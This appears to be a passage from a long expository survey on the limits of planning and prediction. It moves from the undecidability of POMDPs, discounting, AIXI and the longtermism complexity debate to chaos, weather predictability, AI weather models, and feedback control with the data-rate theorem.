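*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability, if plans can be any length. The proof adapts a result about machines that have a fixed amount of memory, read a string of symbols and flip coins. The string corresponds to the plan, and the contents of the machine's memory to the hidden state of the world.

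The proof that this is undecidable uses a plan that writes out every step in the run of a computer program. The plan leads to the goal only if the record is correct and ends with the program stopping. Checking the record requires comparing long blocks of symbols, for instance to see whether they have the same length. A machine with fixed memory can't count the symbols in an arbitrarily long block, but it can flip a coin for each one. A block of *n* symbols gives all heads with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so the probabilities for blocks of different lengths differ by at least a factor of two.

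A long block of coin flips rarely comes up all heads, but the plan can repeat the record enough times for such rare events to happen. The plan then has a high probability of success if the record is correct and a low one if it is false. So a plan with a high probability of success exists exactly when the program stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a program stops. Because the program may run for any length of time before stopping, the proof cannot set a fixed limit on the length of plans.

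Estimating the probability of success roughly is no easier, because the probability is either high or low and a rough estimate would be enough to tell which. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* reports that no algorithm can always calculate the best chance of reaching a goal to within one third. *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) reports that no algorithm can always approximate the best long-run average reward either, even for an agent that receives no signals.

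That work also proves that a strategy with a finite memory can always come as close as one likes to the best long-run average. A computer that tries strategies with more and more memory will eventually find one that is close enough, but it can't always recognise that it has. An agent can therefore act almost optimally without being able to prove it. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) shows that if the world reveals its true state often enough, a computer can estimate the best average in exponential time.

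The 1999 abstract extends the undecidability results to approximation in general, but Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, claim this only for objectives without discounting. The table shows why the difference matters. In it, "finite" means a horizon no longer than the number of states, and the rows on approximation concern the worst case.

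| What the agent sees | Horizon | Finding the exact best value | Coming close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The state, from a full list | finite or endless | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| The state, described by facts | endless | EXP-hard | EXP-hard |
| Nothing | finite | NP-complete | fast only if P = NP |
| Imperfect signals | finite | PSPACE-complete | fast only if P = PSPACE |
| Imperfect signals | endless, discounted | undecidable | computable, often slowly |
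| Imperfect signals | endless, judged by average reward or reaching a goal | undecidable | undecidable |

### What discounting does

With a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, a reward *t* steps ahead counts *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as the same reward now. If every reward is between 0 and *r*<sub>max</sub>, everything after the first *N* steps is worth at most

*γ*<sup>*N*</sup>*r*<sub>max</sub> + *γ*<sup>*N*+1</sup>*r*<sub>max</sub> + … = *γ*<sup>*N*</sup>*r*<sub>max</sub> / (1 − *γ*).

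*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses this bound to prove that one can approximate discounted values to any precision. The whole future is worth at most *r*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − *γ*), so the part after step *N* is at most a fraction *γ*<sup>*N*</sup> of that. To make this fraction no larger than *δ*, the agent has to look ahead

*N* = ln(1/*δ*) / ln(1/*γ*)

steps, rounded up. This is often called the effective horizon.

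| Discount factor per step | Steps until at most 1% can remain | Steps until at most 0.01% can remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 9,206 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can therefore plan for 44 steps and ignore the rest. It loses at most 1% of the highest conceivable total, though this may be more than 1% of what the best policy can earn. The same method works for an agent that values later rewards as much as earlier ones but might not survive to collect them. For example, if a firm has a 10% chance of closing each month, its expected earnings shrink by a factor of 0.9 each month.

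Discounting limits the horizon but not the number of states. In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published sparse sampling, a method that avoids listing the states. It needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state. The agent simulates each action several times from the current state, does the same from every state it reaches, down to the effective horizon, and then works backwards through the tree as in dynamic programming. With *A* actions, *C* samples of each and a horizon of *H* steps, the tree has about (*AC*)<sup>*H*</sup> branches, however many states the world has.

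The number of simulations still grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and ten samples of each, seven steps need about 1.3 billion simulations, and 44 steps need about 2 × 10<sup>57</sup>. Ten samples are also far fewer than the guarantee requires. Kearns and colleagues proved that any method with access to the world only through a simulator needs exponentially many simulations in the worst case. The hard case is a tree of choices with a reward at the end of a single branch, much like the narrow peak that an agent can miss in a black-box objective.

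Practical planners spend most of their simulations on promising actions. In 2010 David Silver and Joel Veness used such a planner on a version of the video game Pac-Man with about 10<sup>56</sup> states, most of them hidden from the player at any moment. Their planner had no useful guarantee at that scale, but it played well. Strong Go programs look ahead a limited number of moves and then use a learned estimate of who is winning instead of simulating the rest of the game.

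### An ideal agent that no computer can run

Dynamic programming and sparse sampling both need a model of the world. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealised agent that has no such model at the start. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards. It gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, so simpler explanations count for more, and discards the programs that don't match what it has seen. With a horizon that ends at step *m*, its action at step *k* is

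*a*<sub>*k*</sub> = arg max<sub>*a*<sub>*k*</sub></sub> Σ<sub>*x*<sub>*k*</sub></sub> … max<sub>*a*<sub>*m*</sub></sub> Σ<sub>*x*<sub>*m*</sub></sub> (*r*<sub>*k*</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*m*</sub>) Σ<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−*ℓ*(*q*)</sup>.

Each *x* is an observation and its reward *r*, and the last sum is over the programs *q* that would produce exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. The alternating maxima and sums are the same backward calculation used in dynamic programming, but over whole histories instead of states.

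No computer can run AIXI. Calculating the last sum requires determining which programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever, and Turing's result rules that out. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that, over an endless horizon, no computer can even produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's choice. They also found a version that settles on a choice within any chosen margin of the best, although an observer may be unable to tell when it has settled.

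Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXI*tl*, is computable. It considers only decision programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per action. Each program must estimate how well it will do, with a proof that it never overestimates. AIXI*tl* is essentially an exhaustive search that runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate, so it needs about *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps for each action. At *l* = 400, only 50 characters of text, there are more programs than the universe could have run, by Lloyd's estimate.

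### Ranking actions by their far-future effects

Some philosophers, called longtermists, want to plan for a future with no obvious end. They hold, roughly, that what matters most about our actions is how they affect the far future, and they often rank actions by their expected value. David Kinney (2022) argues in *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* that these values may be too hard to compute to guide anyone's choices.

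Kinney's argument has three premises: people should spend resources to make a terrible enough event less likely if it has any chance of happening, they shouldn't if it has no chance, and there may be no efficient way to tell which events have a chance.

The third premise comes from Gregory Cooper, who proved in 1990 that exact reasoning in belief networks is NP-hard. A belief network is a list of facts, with links showing which facts directly affect the probabilities of others. Suppose a coin toss sets each switch in the three-switch puzzle. The puzzle's network has one fact for the position of each switch, one for whether each rule holds, and a final fact for whether both rules hold. Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules, so the final fact has a probability of 5/8. In a network built the same way from a large 3-SAT puzzle, the final fact has a positive probability exactly when the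 puzzle has a solution.

Kinney considers the objection that some harms may be too unlikely to be worth preventing. If no harm exceeds *b* and no precaution costs less than *c*, only events with a probability above *c*/*b* can be worth preventing. Kinney argues that checking whether an event's probability exceeds this threshold is also NP-hard whenever the threshold is below one half. The proof doesn't work, because it relies on finding that either an event or its opposite has a probability above the threshold, which is always true for such thresholds.

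The claim itself is correct, however. Suppose an alarm sounds if the event happens or if an independent lottery with a probability of exactly *c*/*b* comes up. The alarm's probability exceeds *c*/*b* exactly when the event has any chance at all. But for a puzzle with 100 switches and a single solution, it would exceed *c*/*b* by less than one part in 10<sup>30</sup>, so a wrong decision would lose almost nothing.

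Estimates are easier to obtain, at least before taking observations into account. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby pointed out in 1993 that one can simulate the network many times and count how often the event happens. About 50,000 runs are enough to be 99.99% sure that the error is below one percentage point, however large the network. Kinney objects that very accurate estimates take a long time. If estimating a probability to within 5 percentage points takes a minute, estimating it to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 174 days. However, the runs are independent, so a thousand computers could share them and finish in just over four hours.

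The more serious difficulty comes from learning, because an agent that observes something must then work out the probability of an event given that observation. Simulation can estimate this by keeping only the runs that match what was observed, but if a hundred independent observations each had an even chance of turning out as they did, only about one run in 10<sup>30</sup> would match them all. Dagum and Luby proved that estimating such a probability is NP-hard even with a single observation, so no method avoids the difficulty in general. In 1997 they found an efficient method for networks in which no link makes an outcome extremely unlikely, although Kinney doubts that longtermists can assume their networks meet this condition.

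All these hardness results concern arbitrary networks, but someone worried about a particular disaster needs an answer from one model of it. Kinney accepts that well-tested models support action on climate change and nuclear war, but sees no comparable models for catastrophes caused by AI. That may be a fair complaint about the evidence, but Cooper's theorem doesn't establish it, because how well a model has been tested doesn't determine how hard it is to compute.

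Readers of the essay also objected that saving a drowning child has far-future effects, so the argument would count against almost any attempt to weigh all the consequences of an action. In a reply to another reader, Kinney added that a tiny positive probability might contradict a person's other beliefs, and that checking for such contradictions is intractable. Such checks are intractable in general, but that also applies to beliefs about next year.

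### From intractable to undecidable

A later post on the forum LessWrong argues that longtermists couldn't compare two interventions even if a genie supplied every probability, so that no inference was necessary. It models the world as an endless POMDP, and an intervention as a first step that restricts which policies remain available. One intervention is better than another if the best policy it leaves available has a higher expected value.

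The post then turns an undecidable problem into a comparison of this kind. Madani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always determine whether *V*, the best value achievable in a POMDP, exceeds a given number *r*. The post adds a new starting point with two actions. "Enter" leads into the POMDP after one step, so it is worth *γV*. "Safe" leads to a state that gives a reward of *r*(1 − *γ*) at every step forever, so it is worth *γr*. "Enter" is better exactly when *V* is greater than *r*, so an algorithm that could always compare interventions would solve the undecidable problem.

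The reduction is valid, but it needs a discount factor below 1, because without discounting "Safe" would give no reward at any step. With discounting, an algorithm can calculate *V* to any precision by looking further ahead. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per year, the discount factor is 0.99, "Safe" corresponds to *r* = 60, and *V* is 60.001. After looking 1,146 years ahead, the algorithm has calculated *V* to within 0.001, which is enough to show that "Enter" is better. It cannot settle the comparison only if *V* is exactly 60, because no finite precision can confirm a tie, but then both choices are equally good. The algorithm can also stop at any point and choose arbitrarily, and it will lose no more than its remaining margin of error.

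So for discounted objectives, undecidability hardly matters in practice to someone choosing between interventions, but intractability remains a problem. Planning 1,146 steps ahead in a large POMDP could take longer than the universe has existed, which is the kind of difficulty Kinney described.

The point about ties doesn't help people who refuse to discount, as many longtermists do on moral grounds. If the objective is the probability of ever reaching a good state, or the average reward over an endless future, no algorithm can approximate the best value in every case. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) quotes Frank Ramsey's 1928 verdict that discounting future goods is "ethically indefensible". Ramsey objected to caring less about later people, not to allowing for the chance that they will never exist. If humanity had at least a 0.1% chance of dying out every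 year, whatever anyone did, expected value would be approximable even without any preference for the present. The effective horizon would be about 4,600 years. But longtermists often hope to remove that risk permanently, and if they succeeded, the bound would no longer hold.

### A short period of instability

In a comment on the post, David Johnston suggested that the future might be unstable for a while and then settle into a lasting state. Planning would then be no harder than a finite-horizon problem that ends when the world settles. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses a similar idea to argue that people can affect the far future. It emphasises the chance to influence which persistent state the world ends up in, including extinction.

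An expected duration of ten years can let a planner treat an open-ended problem as finite with little error, even if the end depends on what people do. The post's author went too far in replying that it can't. If the expected duration is at most ten years under every possible policy, the chance that the instability lasts more than 1,000 years can't exceed 1%, because otherwise those cases alone would raise the average above ten years. Ignoring them would change the expected value by at most 1% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. If the world has at least a 10% chance of settling each year, whatever people do, planning for 44 years is enough to stay within the same 1% limit.

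But these limits have to hold for every policy. If some policy could keep the world unstable indefinitely, a planner couldn't ignore the distant future without first ruling out that policy. Johnston noticed a related problem, that the most valuable outcomes might lie in the unstable futures.

The author also argued that nobody could verify whether the world had settled into a good state or only appeared to. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can determine in all cases whether a program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But the author had already assumed a genie who supplies every probability. A POMDP includes a value for each state, and the planner can average over states that look alike without identifying the real one. The objection matters only to people without a genie, who must work out for themselves what a complicated system will do.

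Without the genie, they may also lack the probabilities. Kollin and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two charities. One saves a child from malaria, worth 10 units, and the other grants a sick child's wish, worth 1. Saving lives might also affect population growth and deplete resources, which would make the future worth −100 instead of 50. Suppose the chance of depletion is 30% after granting the wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% after saving the child. Granting the wish then has an expected value of 6 units, and saving the child has an expected value between −60 and 15. These numbers are easy to calculate, but there is no reason to choose a particular probability within the range.

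### Claiming only a good estimate

Few people claim to have found the best possible policy for the far future, but the LessWrong post argues that, without a bound on its error, even an estimate that favours one intervention over another tells us about the estimating method, not the interventions. Its author objects only to presenting expected value as public proof that one cause matters more than another, not to using it as a private rule of thumb.

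The theorems support this for anyone who claims a method that works for every model, but they don't rule out bounding the error in one model. For discounted POMDPs, some solvers calculate a lower bound on the best value from a policy they have found, and an upper bound from an easier version of the problem, such as one in which the agent can see the true state. If the lower bound for one intervention is above the upper bound for the other, the first is proved better in that model, just as researchers proved the Swedish tour optimal without a fast algorithm for every map. If the ranges between the bounds overlap, further computation may separate them, or the two interventions may be too close to rank.

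## How far ahead can a chaotic world be predicted?

How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted depends mainly on how fast small errors grow. Meteorologists can't predict the weather on a particular day much more than two weeks ahead, but astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in its orbit for roughly the next 100 million years. The weather and the Earth's orbit are both chaotic. If two copies of either started in almost the same state, the difference between them would grow exponentially, which is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

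Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with a small error *δ*<sub>0</sub>. In a chaotic system, the error after a time *t* is about *δ*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*λt*</sup>, as long as it remains small. The average growth rate *λ* is the Lyapunov exponent, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest she can tolerate. Setting *δ*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*λt*</sup> equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction time:

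*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*<sub>0</sub>).

Each tenfold improvement in the precision of her measurements increases *t* by the same amount, (ln 10)/*λ*, or about 2.3/*λ*.

In 1989 Jacques Laskar estimated that 1/*λ* is about 5 million years for the inner planets. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would therefore grow to 150 million km, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in about 115 million years. Reducing the initial error to 1.5 metres would delay this by only 11.5 million years.

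### Pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a case with much faster growth. A ball bounces between three discs on a flat, frictionless table. Each disc has radius *R* = 2 cm, and the gaps between the discs are *L* = 5 cm wide.

If the ball is aimed a distance *b* to one side of a disc's centre, it hits the disc at an angle *θ* to the surface's perpendicular, where *b* = *R* sin *θ*. Moving the path sideways by a tiny d*b* changes this angle by d*b*/(*R* cos *θ*), which is at least d*b*/*R*. The direction of the rebound changes by twice as much. When the ball reaches the next disc, the old and new paths are at least (2*L*/*R*) d*b* apart, which is five times the original error.

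Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million. An error of 10<sup>-10</sup> metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about four bounces (ln 1,000/ln 5).

The error grows a little faster than Heninger calculates, because Heninger ignores that the two paths are already spreading apart when they reach the next disc. With this included, the error grows nearly sevenfold per bounce for a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two discs. An atom-sized error then reaches the size of a disc after about ten bounces.

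Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also limits how precisely the ball can be positioned, but the limit is much finer than the width of an atom, which is what Heninger claims it to be. Under the principle, the uncertainties in an object's position and momentum, multiplied together, can't be less than *ħ*/2. Momentum is mass times velocity, so a heavy object can have a very precise position and velocity at the same time. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise between the two leaves an error in position of about 10<sup>-17</sup> metres by the next disc. This is ten million times smaller than an atom, but because the error grows by Heninger's factor of five at each bounce, the extra precision would make only ten more bounces predictable, for a total of 22.

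In practice, jiggling atoms in the discs would spoil the forecast sooner. But even if someone removed every other source of error, the quantum limit would remain. Heninger points out that the ball's quantum wave spreads at the same exponential rate as an ordinary measurement error. Once it covers the whole table, quantum mechanics gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place. (Expert players avoid this part of the board, so the calculation doesn't show how well someone can play.)

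### Three black holes

Gravity can amplify errors far more than pinball does. In 2020 Tjarda Boekholt, Simon Portegies Zwart and Mauri Valtonen simulated groups of three bodies with no overall rotation, which tend to pass very close to one another. They ran each simulation until the group broke up, and then ran it backwards to see whether the bodies returned to their starting positions. If they didn't, the researchers repeated the calculation with more digits of precision.

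The number of failures fell steadily as the precision increased. From this trend, the researchers estimated that up to 5% of such groups of massive black holes would need precision finer than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10<sup>-35</sup> metres. If the black holes start a light-year apart, an error of that size must grow more than 10<sup>50</sup>-fold before it matters.

They called these systems fundamentally unpredictable, because no known theory explains what a distance shorter than the Planck length would mean. That conclusion goes beyond the simulations, which treated the black holes as points obeying Newton's laws. Real black holes can merge, and they lose energy by giving off gravitational waves. Even in the simulations, at least 95% of the groups did not need precision finer than the Planck length.

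### When better measurements stop helping

In all these examples, the formula allows a forecast of any length if the starting error is small enough. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there may be a limit to how far ahead a flow with motions of many sizes can be predicted, however small the starting error.

The argument is that errors in the smallest whirls spoil the forecast for whirls twice as large, and then spread to still larger ones. Each stage takes about as long as a whirl takes to turn over. In atmospheric turbulence at scales below about 400 km, this time is proportional to the whirl's size to the power 2/3, so halving the size shortens it by 37%.

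Suppose errors take 24 hours to spread from whirls 200 km wide to whirls 400 km wide. They then take about 15 hours to spread from 100 to 200 km, 9.5 hours from 50 to 100 km, and so on. Even with infinitely many stages, the total is only

24 / (1 − 2<sup>−2/3</sup>) ≈ 65 hours.

Measuring ever smaller whirls could never delay the errors at 400 km by more than that. In real air, friction smooths out whirls smaller than about a millimetre. The ordinary formula applies again at that scale, but errors grow so fast that a tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by only seconds. For larger weather systems, each stage takes about the same time, so better measurements still help today's forecasters.

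### How far ahead meteorologists can forecast

Lorenz used a very simplified model of turbulence. In 2019, Zhang, Sun and colleagues used two detailed global models in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* One was the European forecasting centre's operational model, with a grid spacing of 9 km. The other was an American model with a 3 km grid, in which the researchers started pairs of simulations from almost identical states and measured how quickly the two simulations in each pair diverged.

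Simulations put the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks. WeatherNation's *Predictability Limit* (2019) reports that forecasts for the regions where most people live were then reliable for nine or ten days, and that new technology might add four or five more. In a reply to critics, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe five more days as the most that anyone could gain. Other simulations have given limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. All these estimates assume that the models amplify errors as the real atmosphere does.

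*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023) tests whether a neural network trained on past weather amplifies errors in the same way. Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather, one of the first such networks to match conventional forecasts, with ICON, a German model based on the laws of physics. They ran each model five times from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021. The differences were as large as the errors in present-day measurements in one set of runs, and a thousand times smaller in another.

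If errors doubled every day, as present-day forecast errors roughly do, making them a thousand times smaller would add ten days to a forecast. Selz and Craig measured errors by their energy, which is proportional to the square of their size, so errors a thousand times smaller began with a millionth of the energy. In ICON, on a 2.5 km grid, that energy grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mainly around storms, which removed most of the advantage of starting with smaller errors. In Pangu-Weather, it grew only threefold in three days, about as fast as the energy of the larger errors. If the atmosphere behaved as it does in Pangu-Weather, sufficiently good measurements would make the weather predictable arbitrarily far ahead.

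The same researchers, Selz and Craig, then tested six neural weather models, including Pangu-Weather. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) reports that none of them reproduced the early growth in a physically consistent way. Some amplified small errors quickly, but because of numerical noise spread evenly over the map, not storms. In two of the models, the rapid growth vanished when they ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

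### Why neural networks forecast well without it

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing growth to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The researchers trained networks on a simple set of equations, also by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at every time step amplified small errors rapidly, as the equations do. Networks trained only on occasional values of the slow variables amplified them far less, but predicted those variables about seven times more accurately.

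Their explanation is that a network can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without following each small motion and its errors. If they are right, the Lyapunov exponent can be misleading in a system with many scales. It describes the growth of the smallest errors, which may level off long before they affect anything the forecaster cares about. Using that exponent in the formula would then give a prediction time that is much too short.

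Pangu-Weather, a set of four networks that predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, shows a similar pattern. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues made long forecasts by repeating one network, the 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2. The 1-hour version also amplified small errors much faster. But it needs 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and its own mistakes can build up at every step, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the simple equations provide.

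### Forecasts beyond two weeks

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural network, from the recorded weather on a date in 2020, compared its forecast with what then happened, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the errors. Across 732 starting times, this reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In 61 cases, they adjusted the starting state using 32 days of later weather, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

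Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting states required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, but argue that such states could not exist if small errors imposed a two-week limit. They suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather systems.

Their results fit the usual limit better than this suggests. When they fitted the starting state to only the first 14 days, the forecast lost its advantage near day 30, about 16 days after the data ended. When they fitted it to 32 days, the forecast lost its advantage around day 37. In both cases, the advantage lasted no more than about two weeks beyond the data used for fitting. GraphCast also doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of small errors, so it can't show whether that growth would ruin a forecast in the real atmosphere.

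Some of the adjustments also corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the recorded weather. At four days, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Vonich and Hakim (2026) later found in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* that adjusting GraphCast itself, without changing the starting state, improved the forecasts by a similar amount. When they accepted only changes to the starting state that also helped Pangu-Weather, the gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. This method may lead to better estimates of the true starting state, but it still uses hindsight.

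About two weeks remains the best estimate of how far ahead day-to-day weather can be predicted. It is less certain whether the limit is as strict as Lorenz thought, because the evidence comes from models that differ in how small errors grow.

### What stays predictable

A forecaster who can't predict the weather in Moscow on a particular day next January can still be confident that January will be colder than July, because that temperature difference depends on sunlight, not on the exact state of the air today. Climate scientists use the same principle to estimate how additional carbon dioxide will change average temperatures decades ahead, although they also have to predict emissions.

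Averages can remain predictable in a chaotic system. One example is the sequence made by starting with almost any number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replacing it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Errors double at each step on average, so someone who knows the starting number to 15 decimal places can predict the sequence for only about 50 steps. But in the long run, exactly a third of the numbers fall below 1/4, and the average of the whole sequence is 1/2.

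Some quantities remain exactly predictable. The pinball in Heninger's idealised game never changes speed, and three bodies under Newton's gravity keep the same total energy, however chaotically they move. Probabilities can be predictable too, which allows useful forecasts even when we can't tell which outcome will happen. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated 2,501 possible futures of the Solar System over five billion years, all consistent with current measurements. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or the Sun.

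Premise 4 therefore matters less when an objective depends mainly on averages or probabilities. A farmer deciding whether to plant an orchard needs to know how often frost will come over the next twenty years, not the dates. But as Heninger and Johnson warn, a chaotic system can have several kinds of long-run behaviour, and a small initial difference can determine which one it settles into. Its averages may then be as hard to predict as its details.

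### Brains and societies

Most plans also depend on what people will do. AI Impacts' review *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and regular behaviour at almost every level, from single neurons to road traffic. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at a retina. Up to 9 flashes a second, every flash produced the same response. Above 9, the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it was chaotic.

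The evidence for chaos in whole brains is less clear. Electrodes on the scalp record the combined activity of millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. AI Impacts considers the evidence for chaos much stronger during epileptic seizures, when errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, a tenfold better measurement would extend a prediction by less than two seconds. AI Impacts also cites a finding that the Lyapunov exponent falls minutes before a seizure, which might give warning of one. But Ying-Cheng Lai and colleagues reported in 2003 that Lyapunov exponents could not predict seizures.

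A person's choices would be unpredictable in principle only if chaos amplified atomic uncertainty enough to change their behaviour. If the uncertainty averages out at some level in between, as may happen when many molecules act together in a neuron, it won't affect what the person does. AI Impacts accepts that nobody has traced every step from atoms to behaviour, but still concludes that completely predicting a human brain is impossible. That may be true of every detail of the brain's activity, but it doesn't settle how much of people's behaviour is predictable. Someone's commute may be easy to foresee even if the exact timing of each neuron's signals isn't.

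There is even less evidence about whole societies. Traffic flow can be chaotic, but AI Impacts is sceptical of similar claims about financial markets, where chaos is hard to distinguish from noise. Traders would also tend to remove any pattern they found by exploiting it.

### Can an agent calculate its own limit?

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that no agent that reasons by algorithm can always calculate how far ahead it can predict. The paper defines this horizon as the longest time for which the agent's predictions stay within a chosen error, whatever the starting state. The argument combines the standard prediction-time formula with Turing's halting problem and Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of proof.

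Those ingredients are well established, but the paper only sketches a proof of its own claim. The sketch relates finding the horizon to the halting problem but doesn't construct a reduction from one to the other. Chaos alone would not provide a reduction. If errors are certain to exceed the tolerance eventually, an agent that knows the rules of its world can calculate the largest possible error after one step, then two, and so on until it finds the horizon. This method could fail only if the largest possible error at some step exactly equalled the tolerance.

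A version of the claim for a single starting state can easily be proved another way. The proof uses a world with a lamp that comes on if a certain program ever stops, and a chaotic dial that moves over a range smaller than the tolerated error. An agent that always predicts "lamp off" will eventually be wrong if the program stops, and will never be wrong if it doesn't. An algorithm that could calculate the agent's horizon in every world like this would therefore solve the halting problem. The difficulty comes entirely from the program and would remain without the dial.

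The argument from Gödel has a similar gap. Gödel proved that a consistent system of reasoning that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This doesn't mean the system can't prove a particular limit on its prediction errors, which is a different statement. Ganguly also suggests that finite prediction limits may explain why language models make more mistakes in long chains of reasoning, but describes this as an illustration, not an empirical finding.

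Even a complete proof would show only that no single method works in every possible world. Meteorologists routinely estimate how far ahead they can forecast by comparing thousands of past forecasts with the weather that followed.

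## Does unpredictability stop an agent from steering outcomes?

An agent can usually bring about a condition and maintain it despite unpredictability, provided it can keep measuring and correcting. Unpredictability does stop it from choosing an action now for its exact effects in the distant future. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean in a minute, but can keep it upright by watching it and moving the hand. Engineers call this feedback control. Chaos can ruin a long plan fixed in advance, but a policy can still work because it responds to errors as they appear.

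### The dispute over pinball

Heninger inferred a limit on skill from the calculation that a pinball's path between three discs becomes unpredictable after about twelve bounces. If nobody can predict what the ball will do, then nobody can plan a strategy that works consistently, however intelligent they are. Some people are still much better at pinball than others, which Heninger explained by noting that expert players mostly avoid the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper and hit it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

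The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this concession defeats the argument. Experts score highly without predicting chaotic bounces, so a limit on predicting them doesn't limit the score. Branwen also imagined a choice between an action that leads to total chaos and one that earns the highest possible reward. An agent can always take the reward without knowing anything about the chaos. More generally, Branwen argued that fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. A player who cared only about the score could also cheat, for example by dragging the ball with a magnet.

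Branwen is right that Heninger's calculation doesn't limit how well someone can play the rest of the game, because it covers only a stretch in which the player can't touch the ball. But Branwen goes too far in claiming that a system that is very sensitive in some places must be very insensitive in others. If you repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole-number part each time, errors double at every step, whatever the number is. An agent in a world like that has no less sensitive region to move to, so it has to control the chaos directly.

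Performance on some tasks has a low upper limit. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares pinball with noughts and crosses, which almost everyone can play perfectly, and with chess, in which machines outplay the best humans. Neither people nor machines can plan the next shot in pinball if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it comes back. AI Impacts accepts that a machine could still beat people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic areas. The low limit on predicting where the ball will be after twelve free bounces therefore doesn't impose the same limit on scoring points.

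### How much an agent has to measure

Now suppose that the player can push the ball after every bounce. Let *x* be the ball's distance from the path the player wants, and let this distance grow fivefold with each bounce, as in Heninger's calculation. If *u* is the effect of the player's push, then

*x*(*t* + 1) = 5*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*).

At first, the player knows only that the ball is within 6 mm of the path, a range 12 mm wide. Each bounce multiplies the width of the range by five, so without measurements it would be 60 mm after one bounce and 300 mm after two. Suppose a crude sensor shows which sixth of the range the ball is in. That narrows the range to 2 mm, and the player chooses the push that would put the ball exactly on the path after the next bounce if it were in the middle of that sixth. After that bounce, the range is 10 mm wide and centred on the path. If the player repeats this,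 the range keeps shrinking, because each reading divides the width by six and each bounce multiplies it by only five.

If each reading distinguishes *M* possibilities, the width of the range changes by a factor of 5/*M* at each step. The range shrinks only if *M* is more than 5, so each reading has to supply more than log<sub>2</sub> 5 bits, or about 2.32, on average. Seven bits every three bounces are enough, because 2<sup>7</sup> is 128 and 5<sup>3</sup> is 125. With two bits per bounce, the range grows by 25% each time and is about five billion times as wide after 100 bounces. Pushes cannot prevent this, because they move the whole range sideways without narrowing it.

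This result is the data-rate theorem. In *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (2009), Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues credit Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter with an influential study of systems with bounded disturbances, and Girish Nair and Robin Evans with studying the case where disturbances can be arbitrarily large.

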